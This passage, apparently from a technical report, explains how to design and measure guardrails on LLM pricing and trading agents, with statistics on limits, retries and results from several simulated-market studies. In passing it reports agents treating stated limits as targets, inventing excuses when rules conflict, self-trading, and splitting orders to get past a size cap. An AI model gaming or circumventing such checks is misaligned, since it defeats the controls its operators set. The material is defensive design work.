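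If firms in a city change each of 44 prices every month for 144 steps, they make 6,336 pricing decisions. A limit of three standard deviations would produce about 17 false alarms per run, because 0.27% of values on a bell curve lie farther than that from the mean. A limit of five standard deviations, or 0.40, allows a rise of up to 49% and would produce one false alarm in about 275 runs.

Both limits would stop a firm from halving its price in one month even if it needed to, perhaps because a rival has started selling the same thing for half as much. Halving is a change of −0.69, or nearly nine standard deviations. If the code moves the price as far as the limit allows each month, the firm needs three months under the tighter limit and two under the wider one. If the code instead rejects the request and the agent keeps asking to halve the price, the price never changes.

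Large price changes are also more common than a bell curve implies. *Kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is 3 for a bell curve, and higher values usually mean more extreme changes. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) reports a kurtosis of 7.75 for changes in UK consumer prices. *Retail Pricing Format and Rigidity of Regular Prices* (2023) reports values from 3.48 to 8.64 for weekly price changes in three stores, depending on the store and how temporary sales are treated.

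To see how this affects false alarms, suppose 95% of changes come from one bell curve and 5% from another three times as wide, and the overall standard deviation is still 0.08. The kurtosis is then about 7.7, close to the UK figure.

| Limit on the logarithm | Largest rise | Largest cut | False alarms per run, bell curve | False alarms per run, fatter tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 27% | 21% | 17 | 77 |
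| 0.40 | 49% | 33% | 0.004 | 15 |
| 0.69 (a factor of 2) | 100% | 50% | almost none | 0.2 |
| 1.10 (a factor of 3) | 200% | 67% | almost none | almost none |

A thousandfold error is a change of 6.9 on the natural-log scale, far larger than the largest sensible change, so a limit can allow sensible changes and still stop the errors most worth stopping. A limit of a factor of 3 lets a firm halve its price and still blocks any jump of ten times or more. But it also allows smaller errors, and an agent that repeats the same one every month could multiply its price by a thousand in seven months, compared with 29 under the tightest limit.

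### Preparing the data

Removing extreme values from the record can hide its fat tails. In the UK data, dropping the top and bottom 2% of changes lowers the kurtosis from 7.75 to 2.90. A developer who trimmed the data this way would conclude that a bell curve fits and that the five-standard-deviation limit is safe.

Leaving old errors in the record loosens the limit. A single thousandfold rise and its correction, among 6,336 changes, raise the standard deviation from 0.08 to about 0.15, and the three-standard-deviation limit then allows a rise of 55%. The developer should therefore delete changes known to be errors but keep large changes that have an explanation.

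Counting months without a change as changes of zero also makes the limit too strict. Suppose a shop changes a price in one month out of eight, and the standard deviation of those changes is 0.08. If the developer includes the other seven months as zeros, the standard deviation drops to 0.028, and a limit of three standard deviations would block about 29% of real changes.

A developer with a long record can avoid these assumptions by setting the limit at the largest sensible change in that record. If the record contains 6,336 independent changes, the rule of three gives at most about three false alarms in the next run of the same length, with 95% confidence.

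Limits set from past data work only if the future resembles the past. One of SimCity's sample prompts includes news of a collapse in the food sector that halved its production efficiency, and a price for accommodation and food services that is 49.4% above its 12-month average. A steady rise of about 7% a month would produce that figure without exceeding any limit in the table. A single jump of that size would exceed even the five-standard-deviation limit, although the collapse might well justify it.

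### Why a band around the starting price fails

A fixed band around the starting price may seem simpler, but the prompts that Feng and colleagues print show how far SimCity's prices moved from their common start of 50:

| Good | Price | Multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mining products | 2.25 | 0.045 |
| Fishing and aquaculture | 187.04 | 3.7 |
| Accommodation and food services | 309.99 | 6.2 |
| Education | 869.00 | 17 |
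| Wood and cork products | 995.83 | 20 |
| Telecommunications | 1,277.03 | 26 |
| Agriculture, hunting and forestry | 1,325.85 | 27 |
| Electricity and gas | 2,046.82 | 41 |
| Food and beverages | 3,093.16 | 62 |

The mining price comes from a different prompt, and perhaps a different run, in which agricultural goods cost only 263.24. A band from 5 to 500, a factor of ten either side of 50, would block seven of these nine prices. A band from 2 to 3,100 would allow them all, but would also let a mining firm raise its price from 2.25 to 2,250, which is the kind of error the band should stop.

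The starting price is a poor reference because it was arbitrary. A limit on each month's change avoids this problem because it moves with the price, but it also makes prices take longer to settle at the start of a run. Going from 50 to 3,093 takes at least 18 months at 27% a month, but only four if the price can triple each month. It therefore makes sense to use a looser limit for the first few months, or to take each good's starting price from an earlier run.

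### Five responses to a violation

*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a language for writing rules for agents. When an agent breaks a rule, the system can end the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or let the model re-examine its plan. For a price, the predefined action could be to clamp the value (use the nearest permitted one), keep the old price or apply a formula. Suppose a firm charges 50, the limit is 27%, and its agent proposes 50,000:

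| Response | Price that takes effect | What the agent believes without further notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 63.56 | That it raised the price to 50,000 |
| Keep the old value | 50 | That it raised the price to 50,000 |
| Use a simple rule | Cost plus 20%, for example | That it raised the price to 50,000 |
| Reject and ask again | Whatever passes next | That its proposal broke a rule |
| Pause for a person | 50 until someone replies | That the decision is pending |

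Clamping suits small violations, since a firm that asks for 28% and gets 27% is barely affected. But it also turns a thousandfold error into the largest permitted rise, even though an absurd price is no evidence that the price should rise at all. If the agent repeats the error every month, the price drifts up to about 890 after a year, which is harder to notice than a single huge jump.

The nearest permitted action can also be the wrong one when no numbers are involved. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent was already at a garbage can, and the simulation has no command for going to one's current location. A repair rule replaced the agent's invalid output with "go to cabinet 1", which sent it away. The log must therefore record both the action the agent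 proposed and the action that took effect, or the detour will look like the agent's own decision.

Keeping the old price is usually safe for a month but becomes riskier as conditions change. It also relies on the agent noticing that the price didn't change. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a test of hallucination in agents, checks whether agents can notice this kind of failure. An agent scores 2 if it recognises that its last action had no effect and adapts, 1 if it responds sensibly without mentioning the failure, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. SimCity's firms see their current price every month, so an agent could spot the difference, but a one-line notice of the rejection is more reliable.

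A simple fallback rule can adjust the price when costs change, unlike keeping the old price, but the new price has to pass the same checks. The school in SimCity charges 1,035 for a unit that costs it about 284. A fallback of cost plus 20% would set the price at 341, a 67% cut that most of the limits above would block. A better fallback would change the old price by the same percentage as the cost has changed.

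Pausing for a person to review an action works if alarms are rare and the decision can wait. Someone could easily review 17 false alarms spread over 144 simulated months. At the same rate, the roughly 300,000 blockchain actions in DX Terminal Pro would have produced about 39 false alarms a day for three weeks, in a market where agents acted every five minutes. The price may have moved by the time a person approves a trade, so the code should run the checks again before making the trade.

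Rejecting the action and asking again keeps the decision with the agent, which is especially valuable in a study of how agents behave, but the agent can get stuck. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) gave an airline's customer-service agent the reason for each rejection and let it try something else. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five trials.

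The check may also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked action with the correct solution to the task. Their rule on cancellations was right all 161 times, but their rule on baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. In a second test, set in a shop, a programming error in the checks blocked corrected retries that the shop's own software would have accepted. Statistical calibration would not have revealed these faults, so a developer should read a sample of rejections for each rule.

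### Warnings, forced stops and half-finished plans

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared two responses to rule violations across seven models. The rules covered which tools to call, in what order and with what values. When the system blocked a forbidden call and issued a warning, compliance improved for five of the seven models. When it ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, compliance was the lowest of all the settings for three models. (The paper's text gives four, but its scores show three.) DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced stops. Its score fell with forced stops because a stopped agent cannot recover.

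Their system blocked a call with a warning but let it through if the agent repeated it unchanged. That exception is reasonable for a rule about the order of steps, and agents in the experiment rarely repeated a blocked call. A pricing system should not include it, because an agent that misreads a unit may well propose 50,000 twice.

Blocking one action can also leave the rest of a plan in place. In SimCity's sample reply for a construction firm, the agent adds two jobs, changes three salaries, sets a price of 2,000 and borrows 30,000. If a check stopped only the price change, the firm would still take on the staff and the debt, but without the revenue expected from the new price. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure midway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. It is safer to check the whole reply before carrying out any of it, and to ask for a new plan if an essential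 part fails.

The developer must also decide what happens if the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the action through in that case, to avoid false alarms caused by bugs. For prices and payments, it is usually better to block the action, because unusual inputs are more likely to crash a check. For example, a new product with no old price could cause a division by zero, and a system that lets actions through after a crash would then accept any price for it.

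### How much a retry helps

If each attempt fails with probability q, and attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability

q × q × … × q = q^k

If each attempt fails independently with probability q = 0.1, three attempts will all fail in one case out of a thousand. In practice, retries are less effective, because the cases that fail once are disproportionately hard.

*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that has a 90% chance of completing each easy task and a 10% chance of completing each hard one. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the agent completes 50% of them on the first attempt. If every task had the same 50% chance, a second attempt at the failed tasks would bring the total to 75%. But nine out of ten of the failed tasks are hard, so the total rises only to 59%.

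Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a coding agent on 500 tasks. The agent completed 59.7% of the tasks with one attempt, 66.1% with two, 68.5% with three and 70.0% with four. If every attempt at every task had the same, independent chance of success, four attempts would have completed about 97%. Each additional completed task cost about $3 on the second attempt and about $10 on the fourth.

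The first retry sometimes helps nearly as much as it would if attempts were independent. *AOI* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems, reports success rates of 31.4% with one attempt, 51.2% with two, 58.1% with three and 66.3% with five. If attempts were independent, the rates would be 53% with two and 85% with five. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slowdown. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, as q^k implies. But the average over many problems improves far more slowly if enough of them have a very low chance of success.

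These figures measure success at difficult tasks, whereas a pricing agent only has to produce a sensible number. If the first price was absurd because of an unlucky token, one retry will almost certainly fix it. If the agent gives an absurd price in 40% of attempts, all three of three attempts will fail 6.4% of the time. If the prompt gives a cost in the wrong unit, every attempt may fail. One or two retries followed by a fallback should therefore provide most of the benefit of retrying.

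The developer also has to choose what the retry prompt contains. Resending the original prompt keeps the bad answer out of the agent's history, where it might encourage more errors, but gives the agent no reason to answer differently. Adding the reason for the rejection shows the agent what to change. Reddy and colleagues suspect that part of their agent's recovery came from these explanations, although they did not test explanations separately from blocking. But an agent told that the maximum is 63.56 may propose 63.56, which has the same effect as clamping.

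### Telling the agent its limit

Stating the limit in the prompt from the start could prevent violations, but the agent may treat the number as a target, as some agents in DX Terminal Pro did with "allocate up to 33%".

Minimums caused an unexpected problem in tests before the launch. Users could set their agent's trading activity from 1 to 5, and Barton and colleagues tried giving agents at each level a minimum share of steps on which to observe instead of trade. They meant these percentages as loose guidance, but the agents treated them as targets. Agents at level 5 then traded on 8.3% of steps, less than those at level 3 (10.7%) or level 4 (12.9%). The team replaced the percentages with descriptions of the levels relative to one another, which restored the intended order. In the live event, trading rose from 2.8% of steps at level 1 to 16.8% at level 5.

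A price limit could have the same effect on a larger scale. If all 44 firms read that they may raise prices by up to 27% a month and treat that maximum as the normal increase, prices will rise almost 18-fold in a year without any firm breaking the limit.

There is also evidence that telling agents their limit does not help. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, had agents repair faulty programs under a cap on the number of tokens they could use. The cap itself reduced the share of successful repairs. Some agents read a sentence stating the cap, while others read an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a placebo. With a medium cap, agents told the cap succeeded 2.8 percentage points less often than the placebo group, a difference small enough to be chance. With a tight cap, they succeeded 4.2 points less often. Giving agents a running count of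 their remaining tokens did not help either.

Agents that knew the cap succeeded 4.4 points more often than agents that read no extra sentence, but an irrelevant sentence raised success by 7.2 points. Without this placebo, the 4.4-point gain would have looked like a benefit of disclosure. Anyone who tests a new warning in a pricing prompt should also compare it with an unrelated sentence.

The experiment used small tasks and mainly one open model. Token budgets also differ from price limits, because agents are bad at estimating how many tokens they will use but can easily compare a price with a maximum. Disclosing the limit may therefore be more useful for prices than for tokens. A reasonable compromise is to omit the exact limit from the standing prompt and disclose it only after a violation, so that most agents never see a number to aim for. If the prompt must include a limit, it should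 describe that limit as a hard maximum and include separate guidance on choosing a normal value.

### When no price is allowed

Rules that are sensible on their own can conflict. Suppose the firm charges 50 and its cost per unit suddenly rises to 70. A rule against selling below cost requires a price of at least 70, but the 27% limit allows no more than 63.56, so the agent can retry forever without finding an acceptable price.

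*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) found that agents facing rules they cannot all satisfy may invent excuses. Code can catch such a conflict before it calls the model by calculating the lowest and highest prices that the rules allow together. If the lowest is above the highest, no price satisfies every rule, and the developer needs to have decided in advance which rule to relax. Here it should probably be the limit on price changes, provided that an independent record, such as a supplier's invoice, confirms the new cost. If nothing confirms it, the cost figure may be wrong, and the system should keep the old price and alert a person.

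## How much guardrails have helped in measured studies

Three studies from 2026 measured the benefit of guardrails by comparing runs that had them with otherwise identical runs that didn't. The studies covered a supply-chain game, a simulated stock market and a group of agents trading cryptocurrency contracts. The guardrails helped in all three, but how much they helped depended heavily on how badly the agents behaved without them.

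### A spending limit in the Beer Game

Agents in the Beer Game tended to order far more beer than anyone wanted. Long and colleagues therefore gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded it. They ran a 20-week version of the game 30 times per model, with and without the limit:

| Model | Mean cost, no limit | Mean cost, with limit | Change | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
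| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% | 42% to 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% | 13% to 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% | 46% to 37% |

These savings are too large to be chance, but their exact size is uncertain. Costs varied so much between runs that the true saving for GPT-5 mini could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. The limit also hardly reduced the variation in that model's costs relative to their average, because the standard deviation fell by 30% and the mean fell by nearly as much.

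Even with the limit, GPT-4o mini had a higher cost than the student teams' average of 3,207. Rewording its objective, without a limit, reduced its cost slightly more, to 3,956. But the same rewording raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22%, so the limit was the safer of the two changes.

In a 25-week version of the game, the researchers capped each firm's spending at twice the total customer demand. Customers want 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that, or 184 in all. If spending is counted in cases, no firm can order more than 368 in total. The factory has the same cap as the retailer, so total orders cannot keep growing from one firm to the next.

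Such a cap would stop an order for 8,000 cases, a thousand times the normal amount, but it would still let an agent order 300 cases in one week, nearly 40 times what customers want.

The researchers could choose a good cap because they knew demand in advance. A real firm has to estimate demand, and Long and colleagues warn that a loose cap gives little protection while a tight one may stop a firm from responding to a real change in demand. The agents probably also knew their budgets, since the prompt template has a slot for budget information. Part of the saving may come from knowing the budget rather than from blocked orders.

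The spending limit also overlaps with other remedies. Showing GPT-5 mini the current customer demand cut its costs by 18%. Combining this with the limit saved 25%, about the same as the limit alone, presumably because both prevent the same over-ordering. If the two worked independently, they would have saved about 38% together. For Llama 4 Maverick, the combination saved 49%, compared with 41% for the limit alone.

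### Why the savings for Qwen range from 3% to 22%

Long and colleagues report savings of 3% to 41% across models. The 3% matches a fall from 728 to 708 in the 20-week game, in a row labelled Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. They also report a saving of 22% in the 25-week game for Qwen-3 4B, a small model that they studied in more detail, which is newer and larger than Qwen2.5 3B.

The games differ in length, and the models differ too unless the label is a mistake for Qwen-3 4B. GPT-5 mini's mean cost without a limit was 2,142 over 20 weeks and 3,927 over 25, so a game that was 25% longer cost 83% more. Over-ordering has more time to build up in a longer game, which gives the limit more to prevent. A 3% saving is also hard to distinguish from no saving in 30 runs, unless the results vary very little between runs.

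### The limit compared with training

The 25-week game also allows a comparison with the training described earlier, which taught Qwen-3 4B to favour decisions that led to lower costs. The mean and worst cost with the limit are calculated here from the percentages in the paper:

| Qwen-3 4B | Mean cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or training | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
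| Spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training reduced the average cost much more, but the limit made the runs just as consistent and removed most of the excess in the worst run. That is a good result for a rule that needs no access to the model's weights. The worst cost comes from a single run in each setting, so the 45% reduction could easily be different in another 30 runs.

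The comparison slightly favours the limit because the researchers set it using the total demand in the test, whereas the model was trained on randomly generated demand.

In the version of the training behind these results, the researchers scored each decision by the later costs of the firm that made it, and pooled experience from across the system. The paper's abstract describes the training as based on system-wide costs, but only the pooling was system-wide. To copy this, a company would need cost records from the whole chain and a model it can retrain.

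Long and colleagues report that adding the limit to the trained model brought "only incremental gains". After training, no firm ordered more than 100 cases in any week, even without a limit, so there were fewer extreme orders left to block. The limit would still be an easy precaution, because 30 runs with one demand pattern cannot rule out a rare extreme order under a different pattern.

### Limits that almost never apply

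A limit can seem sensible and still have almost no effect on how agents behave. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) describes a similar four-firm supply chain with hard rules. No company could spend more cash than it had, exceed its production capacity or order more than 60 units at once. The order limit was about five times customer demand, which was about 12 units per period.

Three small models each made 288 decisions, and the rules blocked between 1 and 7 per model. Eight of the nine blocked orders cost more than the company could pay, and the other exceeded the supplier's capacity. The 60-unit limit did not block any orders.

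Orders still swung widely, with a variance 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. Agents often ordered nothing for a few periods and then bought in bulk. One typical retailer alternated between ordering nothing and ordering 12 to 24 units, which is far below the limit but enough to disrupt the firms upstream.

Amar ran no games without the rules, so the experiment doesn't measure what they prevented. It does show how small comparisons can mislead. When Amar reran the games of one model, GPT-6 Luna, with identical demand, the supplier's variance ratio in one game was 8 the first time and 134 the second. A guardrail added between those two runs would have appeared to make the ratio about 17 times higher.

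### Order checks in a simulated stock market

In the November 2026 TradeGauntlet study, Nandi and colleagues measured both what a guardrail prevented and its drawbacks. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in a simulated stock market. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and the agent could place or cancel orders once a minute.

In one task, the agent was a *market maker*, a trader who offers to buy and sell the same share at slightly different prices and earns the difference. A market maker that changes its prices carelessly can trade with itself, because its new offer to buy may match its earlier offer to sell. Surveillance systems check for such trades because they can make a market look busier than it is without changing what the account owns.

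The order checks rejected any order that would trade against the account's own offers. They also rejected very large orders and offers at more than two prices on the same side of the market, and they capped the total quantity on offer on each side. The table shows Sonnet's market-making sessions. A *two-sided trade* here is a unit that the agent both bought and sold:

| Prompt | Order checks | Sessions with a self-trade | Mean two-sided trades |
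|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | Off | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | On | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| With a reminder about conduct | Off | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| With a reminder about conduct | On | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Averaged over both prompts, Sonnet made 3.2 fewer two-sided trades per session with the checks, a drop of about 15% (95% interval 1.9 to 4.3 trades). The drop was 21% without the reminder and 8% with it. The study counts these agents' trades but not their profits, so it is unclear how much money the lost trades were worth.

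Most of the loss probably came from rules unrelated to self-trades. Of the 89 orders the checks rejected, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, 16 would have been self-trades, and 9 exceeded the cap on total quantity. A developer who only wanted to prevent self-trades could use the self-trade check alone and might lose far fewer legitimate trades, but the researchers did not test this with Sonnet.

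The one-sentence reminder had much of the same effect. Without any checks, it reduced the number of sessions with self-trades from 10 to 2, and across all of Sonnet's sessions it had no detectable effect on two-sided trades. It was less useful for Haiku, which had self-trades in only 3 of 240 unchecked sessions. The reminder reduced Haiku's two-sided trades by 2.8 per session and made more of its replies unreadable, as described earlier.

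The other task was to buy 40 units cheaply. Neither model triggered any alerts, even without checks, so the checks had no benefit. The cap on total quantity also reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by 5 percentage points.

### Why the checks had to produce zero alerts

The fall from 10 sessions to none partly follows from how the checks and alerts were defined. The alert triggers when one account is both buyer and seller in a trade, and the check rejects every order that would cause such a trade. If the code works, the alert can't trigger while the check is on, whatever the agent tries.

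The checks did prevent self-trades, since Sonnet traded with itself when nothing stopped it. But having zero alerts doesn't show that the agent behaved better or that the alert system detects misconduct well. The checks rejected 16 self-trades that Sonnet attempted, so it was still making the mistake.

Nandi and colleagues prove a more general version. If a check caps the total quantity an account has on offer at m times the normal quantity in the market, an alert set to trigger at k times the normal quantity can never trigger when m is smaller than k. In their simulator, m is 2 and k is 3. If the normal quantity is 10 units, the check stops the account at 20, but the alert triggers only at 30.

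To measure how well the agent itself performs, a developer has to count its proposals, as with the settlement rate in DX Terminal Pro.

The evidence covers two models from one company, with one wording of each prompt. Sonnet's 30 sessions per setting used only 15 different market histories, each run under two assumptions about how prices respond to orders.

### How trading agents chose their risks

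The team that ran DX Terminal Pro later opened a second system, DXAP, where users create agents that trade *perpetual futures*, contracts that follow an asset's price and never expire. A trader puts up collateral and takes a position several times larger. The ratio of the position to the collateral is the *leverage*. If losses use up nearly all the collateral, the exchange closes the position, which is called *liquidation*.

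*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,400 positions that trading agents opened and closed between June 8 and July 24. Most of the accounts held $10,000 of pretend money but traded at live prices. The agents lost money as a group. Only 205 positions (3.2%) ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing positions.

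The agents did not adjust their leverage to the market's volatility. When the researchers divided the positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving, median leverage was 5 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the calmest group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

At a leverage of 5, a price move of about 20% against the position uses up the collateral. Assuming hourly moves were independent, the standard deviation of daily price changes was about 1.5% in the calmest markets and about 8.6% in the most volatile ones. A 20% move was therefore much more likely in the volatile markets.

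Much of this was the users' choice rather than the model's. Users set their agent's appetite for risk on a five-point slider, and each extra point raised leverage by about 0.4. Differences between agents explained 60% of the variation in leverage. A check for outputs no sensible person would choose may not flag leverage that the user more or less asked for.

### An automatic exit rule

The exit rule in the study attaches two automatic orders to each position when the agent opens it. A *stop* closes the position at a 2% loss, and a *target* closes it at a 4% gain. The rule would have improved the average result per position by 39 basis points (95% interval 21 to 57), or about $20 on a $5,000 position.

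About 60% of the gain came from avoiding liquidations. For the 205 liquidated positions, the rule improved the result by an average of 717 basis points. Spread over all 6,400 positions, that is

205 × 717 / 6,400 ≈ 23 basis points

The other 16 came from ordinary positions, where agents often waited too long to take a profit. Of all positions, 43% were ahead by at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, and almost half of those still closed at a loss.

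Barton and colleagues describe the comparison as paired, meaning that it compares two results for the same position. An agent can close a position only once, so one of the two results must be a calculation of what the rule would have done. Pairing strengthens the comparison by removing differences between agents and markets. The researchers also accounted for the tendency of positions opened on the same day to rise and fall together. Treating these positions as independent would have made the interval about 2.5 times too narrow.

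This kind of calculation leaves out some things that matter in a live market. The simulated accounts had no slippage, so a stop always closed a position at its set price. In a crash, a real stop may close it at a much worse price. The agent might also respond to an automatic exit by reopening the position. On the other hand, the simulation liquidated positions later than the real exchange would, so liquidations might be more common in practice and the rule more valuable.

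*Optimal Stop-Loss and Take-Profit Parameterization for Autonomous Trading Agent Swarm* (Li, Laryea and Ihlamur, 2026) replayed more than 900 past trades under 8,960 combinations of exit settings. The best combination used a 10% stop-loss instead of the system's 25%, and raised the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the standard deviation of returns) from 0.42 to 0.53. Results like this depend on the period tested.

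Li and colleagues had planned to choose the settings on older trades and test them on the newest 30%. But the newest trades fell in the first phase of the Iran war, and the test ratios were as low as −5. They then shuffled the trades before dividing them, which made the results look much more stable but, as they acknowledge, hides the risk that the market will change. Choosing the best of 8,960 combinations also favours settings that happened to suit those 900 trades. This is less of a problem for the 39 basis points, because Barton and colleagues compared only 16 exit rules, and 11 of them did measurably better than the agents' own exits. However, Barton and colleagues' data cover less than seven weeks.

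None of the 16 rules made the agents profitable. With the best rule, the agents lost 9.5 basis points per position, though the interval around that estimate includes a small profit. That rule reduced the losses from bad trades but did not improve the agents' choice of trades.

In one 48-hour period, a software quota prevented the system from attaching the protective order to 24 of 35 newly opened positions. The researchers recommend opening the position and attaching the order in a single operation, so that neither can happen without the other.

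### Agents that stated their liquidation distance

The researchers also tried a remedy in the prompt, asking agents to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents stated this distance for 45% of the positions they opened. Of those positions, 5.8% were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the rest.

Stating the distance did not necessarily cause the losses. Nobody assigned agents at random to state it or not, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Barton and colleagues interpret the statement as a sign of aggressive intent. They also report that agents chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated the distance, so the extra liquidations must have come from something else, such as what the agents traded or how long they held it.

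A difference in strategy could explain nearly the whole gap in liquidation rates between positions with a stated distance and those without. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency held about 11% of the positions but had 128 of the 205 liquidations. About 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% for everyone else. If this group always stated the distance, and stating it had no effect, the liquidation rate would be about 5.5% for positions with a stated distance and 1.4% for those without. This assumption is extreme, but it gives rates close to the real ones.

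The comparison also leaves out the trades that agents decided against. If an agent calculates the distance, sees that it is too small and doesn't trade, there is no position to count. The remedy could therefore prevent some bad trades and still look harmful, because only the more aggressive agents would go ahead. Under Barton and colleagues' own research rules, comparisons among the trades agents chose to make are only descriptive and can't show causes.

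Agents that made the statement took positions just as large as the others, which is a reason not to rely on it as protection. Finding out whether it helps or harms would require giving the instruction to a random half of the agents and comparing everything both halves did afterwards, including the trades they declined.

The team also tested whether code could identify dangerous orders before they took effect. Using 25 facts about the market and the account, the code flagged the riskiest 10% of orders and caught 57 of the 205 liquidations. About nine in ten flagged orders did not end in liquidation, so blocking them all would have stopped many ordinary trades. Adding a small language model's assessment of the situation raised the number caught to 71.

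### The thousandfold error

The guardrails in these studies mostly restrained ordinary bad habits, such as over-ordering after a shortage or holding on to a losing position. They helped most where the habit was common and costly. They added little for the trained Qwen-3 4B, and Haiku rarely made the mistake the order checks prevented best. A limit is therefore unlikely to cut average costs by 25% or 40% for an agent that already prices sensibly.

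None of the studies measured the effect of a guardrail on the thousandfold error that Feng and colleagues warned about. Most were too small for one to be likely. If such an error occurred once in 100,000 decisions, 30 runs of the 25-week Beer Game (3,000 decisions) would contain 0.03 on average, and all of TradeGauntlet's Claude sessions together (about 20,000 replies) would contain 0.2. TradeGauntlet's simulator also limited the account's total position in every session, including those listed as having no checks, so an order a thousand times too large could not have done its full damage.

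Agents in the DXAP system completed 231,638 rounds of decisions by mid-August. At the same error rate, that many rounds would include about two absurdly large orders, with a 90% chance of at least one. But the study sorts its results by strategy, leverage and market conditions, and does not report how many such orders occurred.

A limit on price changes would block a thousandfold rise, and confirming this hardly requires an experiment. The open questions are how often agents propose such a price and how much harm it does when nothing stops it.

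## What still gets past the checks

Most of the checks described so far compare a single action by one agent with a numerical limit. They are good at stopping a thousandfold price increase in one step, but much worse at stopping the same increase spread over fifty steps, or hundreds of individually sensible trades made in the same hour. Some checks also cause harm themselves.

### Drift, and a book about flies

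A 10% cap on each price change still allows a very large change over a long run. If an agent has a reason to keep raising its price and uses the full 10% at every step, the price is about 10.8 times higher after 25 steps (1.1^25).

The best-known example involved two simple pricing programs and no language model. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic by Peter Lawrence. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

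Eisen watched the page and worked out the sellers' rules from the ratio between their prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each rule makes some sense alone. profnath presumably wanted to have the lowest price by a tiny amount. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin to cover the purchase. Together, the two rules made prices spiral upward. If profnath had undercut its rival by more than about 21%, the product of the two multipliers would have been below 1 and both prices would have fallen every day instead.

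The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Getting from $134.97 back to the peak would take 51 rounds. A 30% cap on each change would allow every increase, and so would the tightest limit calculated earlier from past price changes, which was 27%.

A cumulative limit would have worked much better. If bordeebook's program had let the price at most double in any 30 days, it would have blocked the third rise, with the price at about $217. But a price that doubles every 30 days still rises a thousandfold in ten months, so the limit mainly gives someone time to notice. A longer window catches slower drift, but it also blocks more legitimate changes, such as price rises for a product whose ingredients double in price over a year.

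A cap based on an outside reference price doesn't loosen with time. A cap at ten times the price of the cheapest used copy, or $355.40, would have blocked the fifth rise. But it is hard to find a reference that doesn't depend on the agent's own price. Each of these sellers was already using an outside price, the other seller's, and this started the spiral. The price of a used copy is also an imperfect guide to what a new copy of a rare book is worth, so the cap here is ten times the reference rather than twice.

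Checks that compare a firm's price with costs and rivals' prices in the same simulated economy can also miss a general rise in prices. If every firm raises its price by a few per cent a month, each price can stay reasonable by comparison while the average climbs indefinitely. The developer also has to set a limit on the average price, and decide what to do when the average exceeds it but no single firm is at fault.

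### Many small actions

A maximum order size has a similar gap. If the maximum is 100 units, an agent whose order for 1,000 is rejected can place ten orders of 100 instead. This is sensible if the maximum exists because a delivery van holds 100 units, but harmful if it exists to limit losses. The agent may not know the reason for the maximum, so the rejection message should include it.

In DX Terminal Pro, a cryptocurrency market where agents acted 12 to 15 times an hour, even the strictest cap on a single trade would have let an agent spend half its money in about an hour. The remedy is again a limit on total spending, but if a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend one full budget at 23:55 and another at 00:05. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period avoids this.

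Code that totals each agent's actions separately can also miss a large combined total. Suppose a company runs 20 purchasing agents and lets each spend $500 a day. If all 20 read the same low stock figure and each orders $450 worth of the same part, the company has spent $9,000 without any agent reaching its limit. A shared budget for the part would catch this, but it would also let the first few agents use up money that a later one needs more, so somebody has to be able to raise the budget.

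The number of orders is a weak warning sign by itself. Traders routinely split a large sale so that it moves the price less, and a rule that blocked small, frequent orders would push agents back towards large ones.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

The agents in the DXAP futures system chose a median leverage of 5 whether prices were calm or volatile, although they should have adjusted it as volatility changed. An absolute bound of 10 would allow these trades, and so would a rate-of-change limit, because the leverage never changed.

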